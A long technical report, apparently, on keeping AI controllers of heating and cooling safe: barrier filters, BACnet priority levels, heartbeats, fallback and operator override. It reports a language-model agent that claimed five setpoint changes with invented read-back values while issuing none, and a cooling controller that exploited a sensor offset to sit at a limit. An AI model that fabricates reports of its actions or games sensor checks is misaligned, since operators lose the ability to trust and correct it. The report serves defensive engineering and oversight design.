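The house loses 0.2 × 18.6 = 3.72 kW, or 0.93 kWh in 15 minutes. It stores 3 kWh per degree, so without heating it would cool by 0.31 °C, to 18.29 °C. Making up the 0.13 °C shortfall takes 0.39 kWh of heat, or 1.56 kW over 15 minutes. If the controller proposes no heating, the filter replaces this with 1.56 kW of heat, for which the heat pump draws 0.52 kW of electricity. If the controller proposes more heat than that, the filter does not change the command.

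| Temperature now | Lowest permitted temperature after 15 minutes | Temperature without heating | Least heat required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 °C | 19.05 °C | 19.18 °C | None |
| 19.0 °C | 18.70 °C | 18.68 °C | 0.20 kW |
| 18.6 °C | 18.42 °C | 18.29 °C | 1.56 kW |
| 18.3 °C | 18.21 °C | 18.00 °C | 2.58 kW |
| 18.0 °C | 18.00 °C | 17.70 °C | 3.60 kW |

The filter has no effect above about 19.1 °C. Below that, the required heat rises steadily until it equals the house's heat loss at 18 °C. A smaller η makes the filter act earlier. With η at 0.1, it would already require some heating at 21.5 °C, which would leave little room for demand response. With η at 1, it would not act until 18.3 °C and would let the temperature fall all the way to the floor in one step, so any error in the model would take the house below it.

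The rule only works if the heating is strong enough to satisfy it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that finding a barrier function that the available equipment can always satisfy is harder than using one. If a fault limited the heat pump in the example house to 3 kW of heat, the filter would require more than that as soon as the house fell below about 18.2 °C. The house would then keep cooling past the temperature floor, even though the filter was working as designed.

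The model also has to be accurate. If someone opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the filter still calculates 1.56 kW, and the house falls to 18.11 °C instead of 18.42 °C, then to 17.8 °C fifteen minutes later. No filter could have kept the house at the 18 °C floor for long, because the house would lose 7.2 kW at that temperature and a 2 kW heat pump supplies only 6 kW of heat. But the filter can compare each measured temperature with its last prediction and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

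### How large the error margin should be

For smaller errors, engineers add an allowance to the rule. If the model may be wrong by 0.1 °C per step, the filter aims for 18.52 °C instead of 18.42 °C, and the required heat rises from 1.56 to 2.76 kW. An allowance of 0.4 °C would require 6.36 kW, more than the heat pump can supply.

Kushwaha and Biron propose a check for this before training starts. It takes half the largest change the equipment can make to the protected quantity in one step and divides it by the allowance, and they treat a result below 2 as a warning. The heat pump can change the temperature of the example house by up to 0.5 °C in 15 minutes, so the result is 2.5 for an allowance of 0.1 °C and about 0.6 for 0.4 °C. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, because one task in their simulations worked at 1.38 and another failed at 0.91.

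Their experiments also show how an allowance can fail. They simulated small drones, recorded data from one controller and chose allowances that covered the model's error about 95% of the time. With newly trained controllers, the same allowances covered the error as little as 3% of the time. The first controller had hardly varied its commands, so the model could not separate the effect of a command from that of the conditions in which the controller gave it. For one motor, the model even got the direction of the effect wrong. When the researchers added larger random variations to the commands during data collection, coverage rose to between 88% and 96% on the drone tasks.

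Buildings can have the same problem. A thermostat runs the heating mostly when the house is cooling down, so a model trained on the thermostat's records may underestimate how much the heating warms the house. Before relying on a learned model in a filter, engineers should collect data while deliberately varying the heating within comfortable limits.

A filter can also interfere with training if it corrects many different proposals to the same safe command. The RL software then receives the same result for all of them and has no information about which was better. This stalled 4 of 10 training runs until Kushwaha and Biron added a small penalty for each correction. The penalty also makes a controller less likely to rely on its filter.

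### Filters that plan ahead

A barrier rule that looks only one step ahead can fail to prevent a violation hours later. If the heat pump is unavailable from five to seven o'clock, a house at 18.6 °C at five would have satisfied the rule until then but would cool to 16.3 °C by seven. It would need to be at 20.6 °C at five to be at 18 °C by seven.

A predictive safety filter deals with this by accepting a command only if it can find a backup plan, meaning a series of later commands that would keep the house within its limits for the whole planning period. If there is no such plan, the filter substitutes the closest command that has one. In this example, heating the house from 18.6 to 20.6 °C at full power takes nearly three hours, so the filter has to plan about five hours ahead. If it planned only three hours ahead, it would detect the problem too late to solve it.

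The filter therefore relies on a forecast as well as a model, and their errors add up over the planning period. Jüni and colleagues cite two building studies that place such a filter behind an RL controller. They object that each filter needs a model of its own building, which makes the method hard to apply to many buildings.

### Two cooling plants in 2021

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment manufacturer Trane, tested predicted limits on real equipment. Their RL controller ran the cooling plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, for about three months each. Every five minutes it chose 12 values, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run.

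The plants had 59 limits on commands and 24 on measured quantities. The software first generated up to 100,000 combinations of commands that met all 59 command limits. For each one, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the most extreme value of each limited quantity over the next 15 minutes. The software averaged the ten predictions and added a pessimistic margin equal to their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagreed. It discarded every combination whose result broke a limit. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement. When no combination was left, control returned to the plant's existing rules. The building management system also ran its own checks and could modify a command, much as Google verifies commands in two places in its own data centres.

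Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they found it very hard to get specific prices for violations from the people who ran the plants. The pessimistic margin widens when the networks' predictions differ, which tends to happen in unfamiliar conditions, but it gives no protection when all ten networks make the same mistake. This happened in early versions because the existing rules had kept many commands almost constant, so the networks learned to ignore those commands. Kushwaha and Biron found the same weakness in their drone models. Luo and colleagues addressed it by choosing the networks' inputs by hand and training only on data from the AI's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data collected under the existing rules.

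Even with sound networks, one standard deviation is a modest margin. If the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a command that the filter only just accepts would break the limit about one time in six.

The controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The measured quantities stayed within their limits most of the time, about as often as under the existing rules. Some limits were tighter than the plant's normal operation, so the filter blocked the AI from doing things that the existing rules did regularly. The engineers and Trane then had to work out which limits were necessary and relax the others. Projects that turn a facility manager's knowledge into written limits should allow time for this, since the managers here had never had to state their limits so precisely.

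### Proving a trained network safe in advance

The aim of certification is to show before deployment that a trained network will never leave its safe range. Ziadi and colleagues attempted this for their Moroccan site. They retrained whichever of their two controllers provided more comfort, with 99% of the weight on comfort, recorded its behaviour in simulation and calculated how far the temperatures could stray in conditions slightly different from the recorded ones.

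The calculation uses Lipschitz constants, which give the most an output can change per unit of change in an input. For example, with constant heating, a one-degree difference in the example house shrinks to 0.98 degrees after 15 minutes. Ziadi and colleagues multiplied such constants, for the network and for the building, by the largest distance between a recorded state and its nearest neighbour, then added the products to get a buffer of 0.997 °C. If every recorded temperature stays at least that far inside the comfort band, temperatures in similar conditions should stay inside it too.

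The paper reports a safety margin of 2.003 °C. This is the comfort band's half-width (3 °C) minus the buffer, and does not mean that every room stayed two degrees away from its limit. The proof also requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but the paper shows only that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The certificate does not follow unless they also stayed within the narrower range.

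The true constants for the building could also be larger than the ones used, which are the largest values found in the simulation data. Only the network's constant comes from a strict calculation. The distances measure how closely the recorded states lie together, so they don't account for a colder winter or a blocked air duct. The paper also reports a 67% reduction in comfort violations, but that result is for the controller before retraining. A certificate covers only one version of a network, so Luo and colleagues, who retrained theirs every day, would have needed a new certificate each time.

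Kushwaha and Biron certify by testing instead. They run the controller and filter together in fresh trials and calculate a statistical bound on the share of trials with a violation. This needs no assumption about the model, but it takes many trials. At 95% confidence, 59 trials without a violation show that fewer than 5% of trials would have one. If each trial is a winter week in a real house, 59 trials take more than two winters, so most of the testing has to be in simulation.

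### Occupant or grid

Ziadi and colleagues check room temperatures, so their certificate, if valid, protects the occupants. The safety filter by Jüni and colleagues enforces the grid operator's request instead, and has no minimum room temperature. When a request arrives, the filter divides the energy the heating may still use by the time left to get an average permitted heating level. It lets the controller exceed this level somewhat when the room is cold or electricity is cheap, and tightens the allowance towards the end.

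The researchers tested it for a month in a simulation of one bedroom in a Swiss apartment. They set the comfort band at 23.5 to 25 °C, higher than normal, because the sunny room otherwise needed little heating.

| Controller | Discomfort (Kelvin-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no grid requests | 97.12 | 134.62 | 40.75 |
| RL, no grid requests | 75.62 | 67.95 | 21.41 |
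| RL with grid requests | 100.56 | 63.68 | 18.07 |
| RL with grid requests and the filter | 103.56 | 69.02 | 19.42 |

The filter added only 3 Kelvin-hours of discomfort. Most of the extra discomfort came from taking part in demand response, and the occupant was slightly worse off with demand-response requests than under simple rules. Jüni and colleagues suggest that grid operators may have to avoid such requests in extreme weather.

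The consequences can be more serious in a less sunny home. The example house normally uses 13.3 kWh over ten hours to stay at 20 °C. If the household accepts a request to use 30% less and the remaining 9.3 kWh is spread evenly, the house cools to 18 °C after about six hours and to 17.1 °C by the end. A filter that enforces only the request would allow this. If the installer adds the 18 °C floor as a final check after the energy cap, the house stays at or above 18 °C but uses about 1 kWh more than the request permits.

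The order of the temperature and power checks therefore determines whether the occupants or the grid bear the shortfall, and the demand response contract has to match that order. A customer who gives up a payment can reasonably put temperature first. But a power limit that protects an overloaded transformer must hold, so a house that cannot stay warm under it needs another source of heat.

### One write path for language-model agents

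Language-model agents can often reach many setpoints through the same interface. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let such agents change setpoints on a working test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command had to go through one piece of software, which checked in this order:

1. whether the setpoint was on the list for that run
2. whether the value was within the permitted range
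3. whether a person had recently written to the plant
4. whether the change respected the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits on change, and the waiting time since the last change

If a command passed, the software wrote the value, read it back from the plant and recorded it. It also recorded refused commands. Reading the value back reveals commands that leave the software correctly but never take effect.

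In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the software refused 25. Fifteen of those were for a setpoint not on the list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the maximum step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not the limits. The agents could learn the limits only from refusals, so the high share of refusals does not mean that they were reckless. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water temperature, which, according to the plant's own documentation, should be adjusted together with the supply air temperature. The list blocked a sensible idea along with any dangerous ones, as filters that do not model the plant usually do.

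The agents still brought the dew point or the temperature into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. They reached the dew-point band in all eight attempts, within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and the temperature band in four of six. One failed run ended after five refusals in a row. In the other, the agent issued no command for more than three hours but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with invented read-back values. Operators should therefore rely on the filter's log rather than the agent's account of what it did. The runs did not test the rule about recent human changes, because nobody sent the plant a command during them.

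It helps if people's commands go through the same checks as the AI's. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that operates a laboratory coating machine. Any interlock that stops an action from the operator's panel also stops the same action from the agent, so the engineers maintain only one set of rules. Nobody has yet tested that system against deliberate attempts to get around it.

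A filter also needs a rule for answers it cannot use. In *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets the heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a simulated office every 15 minutes.

The software rejects an answer if its format is wrong, a value is missing, a setpoint is out of range or the heating setpoint is not below the cooling setpoint. It then falls back on simple rules without asking the model to try again, and keeps the fallback values within the same bounds. The software used these rules in about 0.07% of decisions, or roughly once a fortnight. This low rate shows that the model nearly always gives valid answers, but a valid answer can still be unsafe. The permitted heating setpoints start at 12 °C, so an answer that would leave people in a very cold room can pass every check.

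### Hardwired cut-outs and false readings

A hardwired cut-out is a switch in the electrical circuit of the equipment it protects. It responds directly to temperature, pressure or current, so it keeps working when a crash or a bad update disables the filter's software. An immersion heater has one that cuts the power if the water gets far too hot, and a heat pump has a pressure switch that stops the compressor. In a large ventilation unit, a frost thermostat can trigger the fan shutdown described earlier. As with grid relays, the AI should not be able to change or reset any of these.

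To protect people from cold in the example house, the installer could wire a mechanical thermostat, set to 16 °C, to start the heating regardless of the controller's command. Some heat pumps accept commands only over a data link, so the installer has to check that the unit has an input for the thermostat and that this input takes priority over the controller. The thermostat cannot help if the heat pump is broken or the power is out. Its contacts can also stick without anyone noticing, so someone should test it every year by cooling the sensing element and checking that the heating starts.

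The mechanical thermostat also has its own sensing element, which matters because a filter can fail when its measurements are wrong. Suppose the thermometer in the example house sticks at 19.5 °C. At that temperature the barrier rule requires no heating, so the filter accepts every command to leave the heat pump off. Ten hours later it has accepted 40 such commands, and the house is at 10 °C. False readings can also trigger unnecessary protection. At the Korean plant, a humidity reading stuck at 0% set off a chain of equipment stops.

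A frozen temperature reading is fairly easy to detect. With the heating off, the example house should cool by about 0.3 °C every 15 minutes, so a reading that has not changed for half an hour must be wrong. The filter should then treat the temperature as unknown and switch to a fallback controller that uses a different sensor. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps in the data with earlier measurements. This is reasonable for choosing an efficient setpoint but risky for a safety check, unless the filter limits how old a measurement may be.

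A constant error, like that of the thermometer next to a lamp, is harder to detect because the reading still rises and falls as expected. An AI controller can learn to use such an error. At one of the cooling plants, the sensor in a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit of 45 °F applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was reading too high. But if the main sensor was reading too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed. Software that has only two conflicting readings cannot tell which is right. Until someone checks both sensors against a third instrument, a filter that guards against cold should use the lower reading, and one that guards against heat should use the higher.

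## Operator override and automatic fallback

A safety filter depends on accurate limits, an accurate model and accurate sensors. When one of them is wrong, control has to pass from the AI to a person or to the fallback controller, the conventional rules that take over when the AI is off. A person can step in only if there is enough time between the first sign of trouble and harm.

### How much time a person has

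With the heating off and 0 °C outdoors, the example house cools to a given limit in:

15 hours × ln(temperature now ÷ limit)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 15 hours is the heat storage divided by the heat loss (3 ÷ 0.2). From 20 °C, the house takes 1.6 hours to cool to 18 °C and 3.3 hours to cool to 16 °C. At −12 °C outdoors, it cools to 18 °C in 58 minutes.

The operator has only part of that time to act, because somebody first has to notice the alarm and work out what is wrong. If this takes half an hour, the alarm has to sound at 18.6 °C, or at 19.0 °C when it is −12 °C outside. If it takes two hours because the operator is asleep, the alarm would have to sound at 20.6 °C, which is above the normal setpoint. At night, therefore, only an automatic system can keep the house at 18 °C.

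Other hazards leave less time to respond. In a server room with 500 m³ of air, 100 kW of servers would warm the air by ten degrees in about a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat. Racks and walls absorb some of it, so the warming takes several minutes.

| Hazard | Time until harm | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| House cools from 20 to 18 °C | 1.6 hours | A person who is awake, with automatic heating as a backup |
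| Full classroom without ventilation | About 15 minutes | People in the room, by opening windows |
| Server room without cooling | Several minutes | Automatic return to conventional cooling control |
| Household panel carrying 115 A on a 100 A breaker | Up to five minutes | An automatic power limit |
| Many large loads leaving the grid together | Seconds | Limits in each device, and protective relays |

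Slow hazards can also go unnoticed. *Legionella* multiplies in a lukewarm tank without anyone feeling a difference, so the tank needs an automatic alarm even though an operator would have plenty of time to respond.

### Sixteen levels of command

When a person steps in, the building has to follow that person's command instead of the AI's. Many building management systems use BACnet, a communication protocol that lets any device on the network write values to the others. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that BACnet resolves conflicting commands by priority. Each protected value has 16 slots, one for each priority level, and level 1 is the highest. A command stays in the slot for its level until somebody releases it by writing an empty value at the same level. The equipment follows the command with the highest priority, or a stored default if all 16 slots are empty.

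Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists the standard uses. Level 1 is for manual life safety, level 2 for automatic life safety, level 5 for critical equipment, level 6 for minimum running and resting times, and level 8 for a human operator. The rest are free, so an engineer can put the AI at level 14. For the supply fan of a school, a very eventful day could look like this:

| Event | Fan speed |
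|---|---|
| The AI writes 40% at level 14 | 40% |
| The operator writes 70% at level 8 | 70% |
| The AI writes 30% at level 14 | 70% |
| Frost protection writes 0% at level 5 | 0% |
| The fire alarm system writes 0% at level 2 | 0% |
| A firefighter writes 100% at level 1 to clear smoke | 100% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 5 release their commands | 70% |
| The operator releases level 8 | 30% |
| The AI releases level 14 | 50%, the default |

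The operator doesn't have to switch off the AI before overriding it, and the AI can keep writing at level 14 without affecting the fan. But when the operator releases the override, the fan goes to the AI's latest command, 30%, which the operator may never have seen.

### When the priority system fails

Suppose the AI controls the heat pump in the example house through BACnet, writes "off" at priority level 14 during a price peak, and then crashes. The "off" command stays in its priority slot, so the default never applies. The house reaches 18 °C after 1.6 hours and about 4 °C after a day. A safety filter that runs only when a command arrives would not help, because the crashed controller sends no more commands.

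The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a counter that the AI increases each time it makes a decision. If the counter stops, a program on the building's own controller releases level 14. The counter has to come from the code that makes the decisions, since a separate process could keep counting after the AI has frozen. Alternatively, each command can have an expiry time. In a house at its planned minimum of 18.9 °C, an "off" command that expires after 15 minutes would let the temperature fall to 18.6 °C, while one that expires after an hour would let it fall to 17.7 °C.

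Both remedies rely on a safe default. If the installer left the default at "off", releasing the AI's command will not turn the heat pump back on. In the example house, control of the heat pump should default to an ordinary thermostat set to 20 °C.

If an operator sets the house to 22 °C at level 8 after a complaint and then forgets about it, the setting blocks all commands at levels 9 to 16. The two extra degrees cost about €0.96 a day, or €86 over three months. The AI's log would still show normal commands. Without a record of what the equipment did, an RL controller trained on that log would also learn the wrong effects for its commands.

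A forgotten "off" command is more dangerous because it also blocks a temperature floor written at level 14. The floor should therefore have its own level above the operator's, such as 7. Anyone who needs the heating off for repairs can use the electrical isolator. Manual commands should expire too, but with a warning beforehand. When one expires, the building should return to the fallback controller rather than the AI, because the operator may have stopped the AI for doing harm.

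**Values without priorities.** Some values have no priority slots. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains that the system then overwrites the old value with the new one. For example, if an operator sets 21 °C, the AI can replace it with 18.5 °C five minutes later. According to Chipkin, physical outputs always have the slots, but the manufacturer decides whether objects that hold other values have them. Setpoints are usually stored in these other objects, and a supervisory controller writes setpoints more often than any other value.

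The installer should test each value by writing to it at two levels, because Chipkin has found that having the relevant properties does not guarantee the protection. If a value lacks it, the AI can write to a separate value, and a small program in the local controller can copy the AI's value to the equipment only when no operator command is active.

A command can also appear to succeed when it has no effect. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* describes an example from a 2026 test of a lighting system in an educational building. The device returned "Property was updated" in response to a command at level 8 while a higher-priority command at level 2 was active. An operator who sees such a message may believe the lights or heating have changed.

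Several smaller problems follow from the same rules:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A release that names no level goes to level 16 and leaves the AI's command at 14 in place | Name the level in every command and every release |
| Two people use level 8, so the later command replaces the earlier one and either person can release it | Give each role its own level and log who wrote what |
| A minimum running time at level 6 keeps a compressor on after an operator's stop at level 8 | Use a hardwired stop for emergencies |
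| A restart empties every slot, including the operator's | Lock the isolator before working on equipment |
| The device accepts a command that a higher level blocks | Read back both the value and the active level |

Many buildings need separate software to log who sent a command, because BACnet does not require devices to record this. Chipkin wrote in 2008 that it had never seen a device that did.

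### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cooling system that AI controls directly and operators can override. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had built software that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and applied themselves. The 2018 version reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It sends the best permitted combination to the data centre, where the local control system checks it again and applies it.

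The system has eight safeguards. Before a command reaches the equipment, the software discards actions in which it has low confidence, and the AI and the local control system each check the rest against their own limits. During operation, the system monitors continuously for violations and keeps the cloud software and the plant in constant contact. If the AI violates a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. The transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes, and conventional rules serve as a backup. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

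Seven of the eight safeguards work without a person, which suits a plant where a failure can do harm within minutes. Gamble and Gao describe the design but do not report how often any safeguard acted, so readers cannot judge from their account how well it performed.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began and around 30% below after nine months. Because the comparison is with an earlier period, other changes at the sites could explain part of the improvement.

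The later evidence comes mainly from other buildings. The trials with Trane described earlier saved 9% and 13% compared with conventional rules that the engineers had already tuned. Luo and colleagues note that demand for cooling is steadier in a Google data centre than in a commercial building, so these lower figures do not discredit the 30%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centre system as confirmed RL, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their RL algorithm as similar to the one used there.

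Few figures from outside Google are available to compare with these numbers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that the best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% less cooling energy, and warns that published savings are often not comparable.

The Trane trials provide useful evidence about fallback. Trane's modified building management system could switch safely between its own rules and the AI, and control alternated between them daily. The fallback therefore ran every other day, in changing weather, rather than sitting unused for years until an emergency. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover from their analysis so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results.

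They also found that the AI saved least in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment runs close to its capacity and leaves little room to optimise. An operator who switches to conventional rules during a heatwave therefore gives up relatively little. Mistakes are also most dangerous under these conditions.

### Should a person approve each command?

Google's operators wanted the AI to have direct control because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Government security agencies have since given more cautious advice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers operational technology (computer systems that control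 physical equipment), which it defines as including building management systems.

The voluntary guidance advises owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a person taking part in the decisions, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

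Google's complaint is plausible because a system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At one minute each, approving them would take an operator 4.8 hours a day for a single plant. The operator would also have to judge each combination of settings either without the AI's predictions or by relying on them.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which researchers call automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A control screen that takes one click to approve a suggestion and ten to change it would add the same kind of effort.

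*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong computer advice made clinicians 26% more likely to make a wrong judgement. If clinicians misjudged 20 cases in 100 without computer advice, they would misjudge about 25 with wrong advice. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse.

Experienced operators may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies without bias had experts doing work that matched their jobs. When studies with experts and realistic tasks did find bias, the signs were much weaker. However, experts in a study judge a limited number of interesting cases, while an operator approving a routine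 setpoint for the 200th time that day is doing something closer to the online workers' task.

There is little direct evidence from building control rooms. Even *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which aimed to compare alarm and AI support for operators, used a simulated plant and 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students.

If people do not approve each command, they depend on alarms to know when to step in. Suppose a large building has 2,000 monitored points, each of which raises a false alarm once every 100 days. The operator would get 20 false alarms a day. If one serious fault occurs each month, there are about 600 false alarms for every real one, so ignoring an alarm is nearly always the right decision. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

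AI can help by sorting alarms. In the *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 71% of data centre operators said they would trust a properly trained AI to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. But an operator who reads only the alarms an AI selects will miss whatever the AI misses, so alarms about the AI itself or any hard limit should go directly to the operator. The engineer can keep these alarms few by restricting them to events that require a person to act and sending the rest to a daily report.

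An operator who rarely runs the plant by hand may lose the skill to do so in an emergency. CISA names this as a risk. Clinicians in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reported that their skills in manual planning and quality checks had faded after they adopted AI. One physicist said, "[I] sometimes doubt myself even when I disagree" with the AI.

The measured evidence of skill loss is less clear. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres. The share of examinations without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI came into routine use to 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the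 fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval includes a drop of about a quarter in the odds of finding such a growth.

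Both studies probably understate the risk for building operators, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out on the screen. When an AI controls a building directly, the operator may not choose a setpoint for months.

Manual control has its own failures. Donnellan and colleagues report that 89% of operators who had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes annual outage analysis report 2026* (2026) names failure to follow procedures as the leading cause of outages that involve human error, and adds that more automation can bring different kinds of problems. Yet only 31% of operators would let an AI choose equipment settings within fixed ranges, down from 35% in 2025, and 16% would let it change the configuration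 of mechanical and electrical equipment. Few of them have direct experience with such tools, so these answers measure trust more than how well the tools perform.

Overall, the evidence is against requiring a person to approve every routine command. Such approvals take hours, and their quality is likely to fall as their number grows. They also don't protect against faults that develop between approvals. CISA's concern about speed is correct, but it supports automatic limits and fallback at least as strongly as it supports human approval. CISA's guidance recommends such measures, including safety thresholds, independent sensors and a return to conventional automation or manual control. Google's operators kept control of the limits.

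Human judgement is more useful for decisions that are rare and leave time to think. In the example house, the AI could change the setpoint between 18.9 and 22 °C without approval. A person would need to approve a plan that goes outside that range once, before the day begins. A person would also need to approve a new limit, a new software version or a return to AI control after a serious fault. An AI that controls a fleet needs stricter oversight, because one wrong command can affect the grid within seconds. A person should approve each fleet event in advance, and the limits in the devices should hold even if that approval was a mistake.

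*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to make such approvals more than a formality. The reviewer can form an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation, and give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Someone else can then audit a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed. Training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. For a building, the trainer could include, without warning, a daily plan that lets a bedroom fall to 15 °C and see whether the operator approves it.

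### When the AI should hand over

CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. For the example house, they could be:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Condition for returning to AI control |
|---|---|---|
| No new command for 15 minutes | Release level 14; the thermostat holds 20 °C | A steady heartbeat for two hours |
| Temperature more than 0.2 °C from the prediction in two steps running | The same, with an alarm | The operator has checked the windows, the sensor and the heat pump |
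| Two thermometers in the same room differ by more than 1 °C | The thermostat uses the lower reading | Someone has checked both against a third instrument |
| Temperature below 18 °C | Heating at full power, with an alarm | The operator knows the cause |
| The filter changes or refuses a quarter of the day's commands | Release level 14 and notify the engineer | The engineer has corrected the AI or the limit |

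The two-hour wait in the first row prevents a weak internet connection from switching the house back and forth between controllers. The other rows require a person, because the fault may still be there when the readings look normal again.

The fallback must not share a server or a thermometer with the AI, or one fault could disable both. It must also enforce the hard limits. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a fallback for buildings that enforces comfort and air-quality limits and prevents deep temperature reductions when vulnerable people are present. Its fallback for power grids rotates cuts among customers and exempts clinics and lifts. Both are meant to keep the system running at reduced performance, since a full shutdown can be more dangerous than the original fault.

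### A good handover

Many local controllers add up past errors to decide how hard to run the equipment. If one keeps adding them up while the AI controls the equipment, its first command after taking over may be far too large. It should start from the equipment's present output and move gradually to the output it calculates. In the example house, the fallback could raise the setpoint from 18.9 to 20 °C in half-degree steps. If the house is already below 18 °C, it should skip the steps and heat at once.

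Besides transferring control smoothly in each house, the fallback has to use the random delays and group numbers stored in each device, so that a server failure does not cause a rebound across the fleet.

An operator who takes over from the AI needs one screen that shows which controller is in charge, why the AI stopped controlling the system, which value is active at each priority level, and which sensors are suspect. CISA recommends defining a known good state in advance, so that operators can tell when to restore the system from a backup.

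Tasks the AI has left unfinished are easy to overlook when the fallback takes over. If the AI has postponed heating the hot-water tank to 60 °C until tonight, the fallback needs the deadline. It also needs the time the compressor last stopped and any commitment to the grid that is still in effect. The building's controller should store this information so that it remains available if the AI fails.

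The operator on duty should be able to end AI control with one action, without asking a manager or the supplier. The action must work when the internet is down, and the AI must have no access to the switch or to the operator's priority level. CISA advises buyers to specify in the contract when AI features can be disabled and to give the operator control over disabling them. Neubauer and colleagues list operators' inability to interpret or override opaque controllers as one of three barriers to using advanced control in buildings, so a reliable way to stop the AI may also make adoption easier.

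Authority to override the AI is of little use if operators harm their careers by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that performance targets not penalise overrides. A company that ranks its operators by hours of AI operation, or pays them a bonus for energy savings, penalises them for stopping the AI. An unnecessary stop usually costs little. The example house uses about €9.60 of electricity a day to stay at 20 °C, so if the AI saves 18%, as MPC did in the Indiana house, a day without it costs about €1.70 extra. Any one operator should therefore be able to stop the AI without giving a reason, but nobody should restart it after a fault until someone has found the cause.

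A fallback needs regular drills because it can break without anyone noticing if nobody uses it. If it breaks once every five years on average and the operator tests it once a year, each fault goes undetected for about six months, so the fallback is out of order roughly 10% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to under 1%, and the daily alternation in the Trane trials would reduce it to about 0.05%.

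*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* calls for drills and simulations before a fallback goes into service. After that, a monthly drill can test both the operators and the equipment. Someone disconnects the AI without warning, by day and at night, and measures how long it takes to bring the building back under control. In the example house, this has to take less than 1.6 hours, the time the house takes to cool to 18 °C. If it regularly takes longer, the alarm has to sound earlier or the response has to become automatic.

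The operators should then run the building by hand for a few hours, choosing the setpoints themselves, to maintain skills they would otherwise lose under direct AI control. The first drills should take place in mild weather, when a mistake does little harm. Later drills should include a cold day, because a fallback that works in April may be too weak in January.

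## Overrides by occupants during demand response

A building's operators can stop an AI because the owner authorized them to. In a home enrolled in demand response, whether an occupant can refuse a command depends on a contract with the utility, and some contracts let the utility suspend the occupant's ability to refuse.

### The Colorado lockout

On 30 August 2022, with temperatures in Colorado above 90 °F (32 °C), Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* quotes a man whose thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C). On social media, some customers reported 88 °F (31 °C) indoors.

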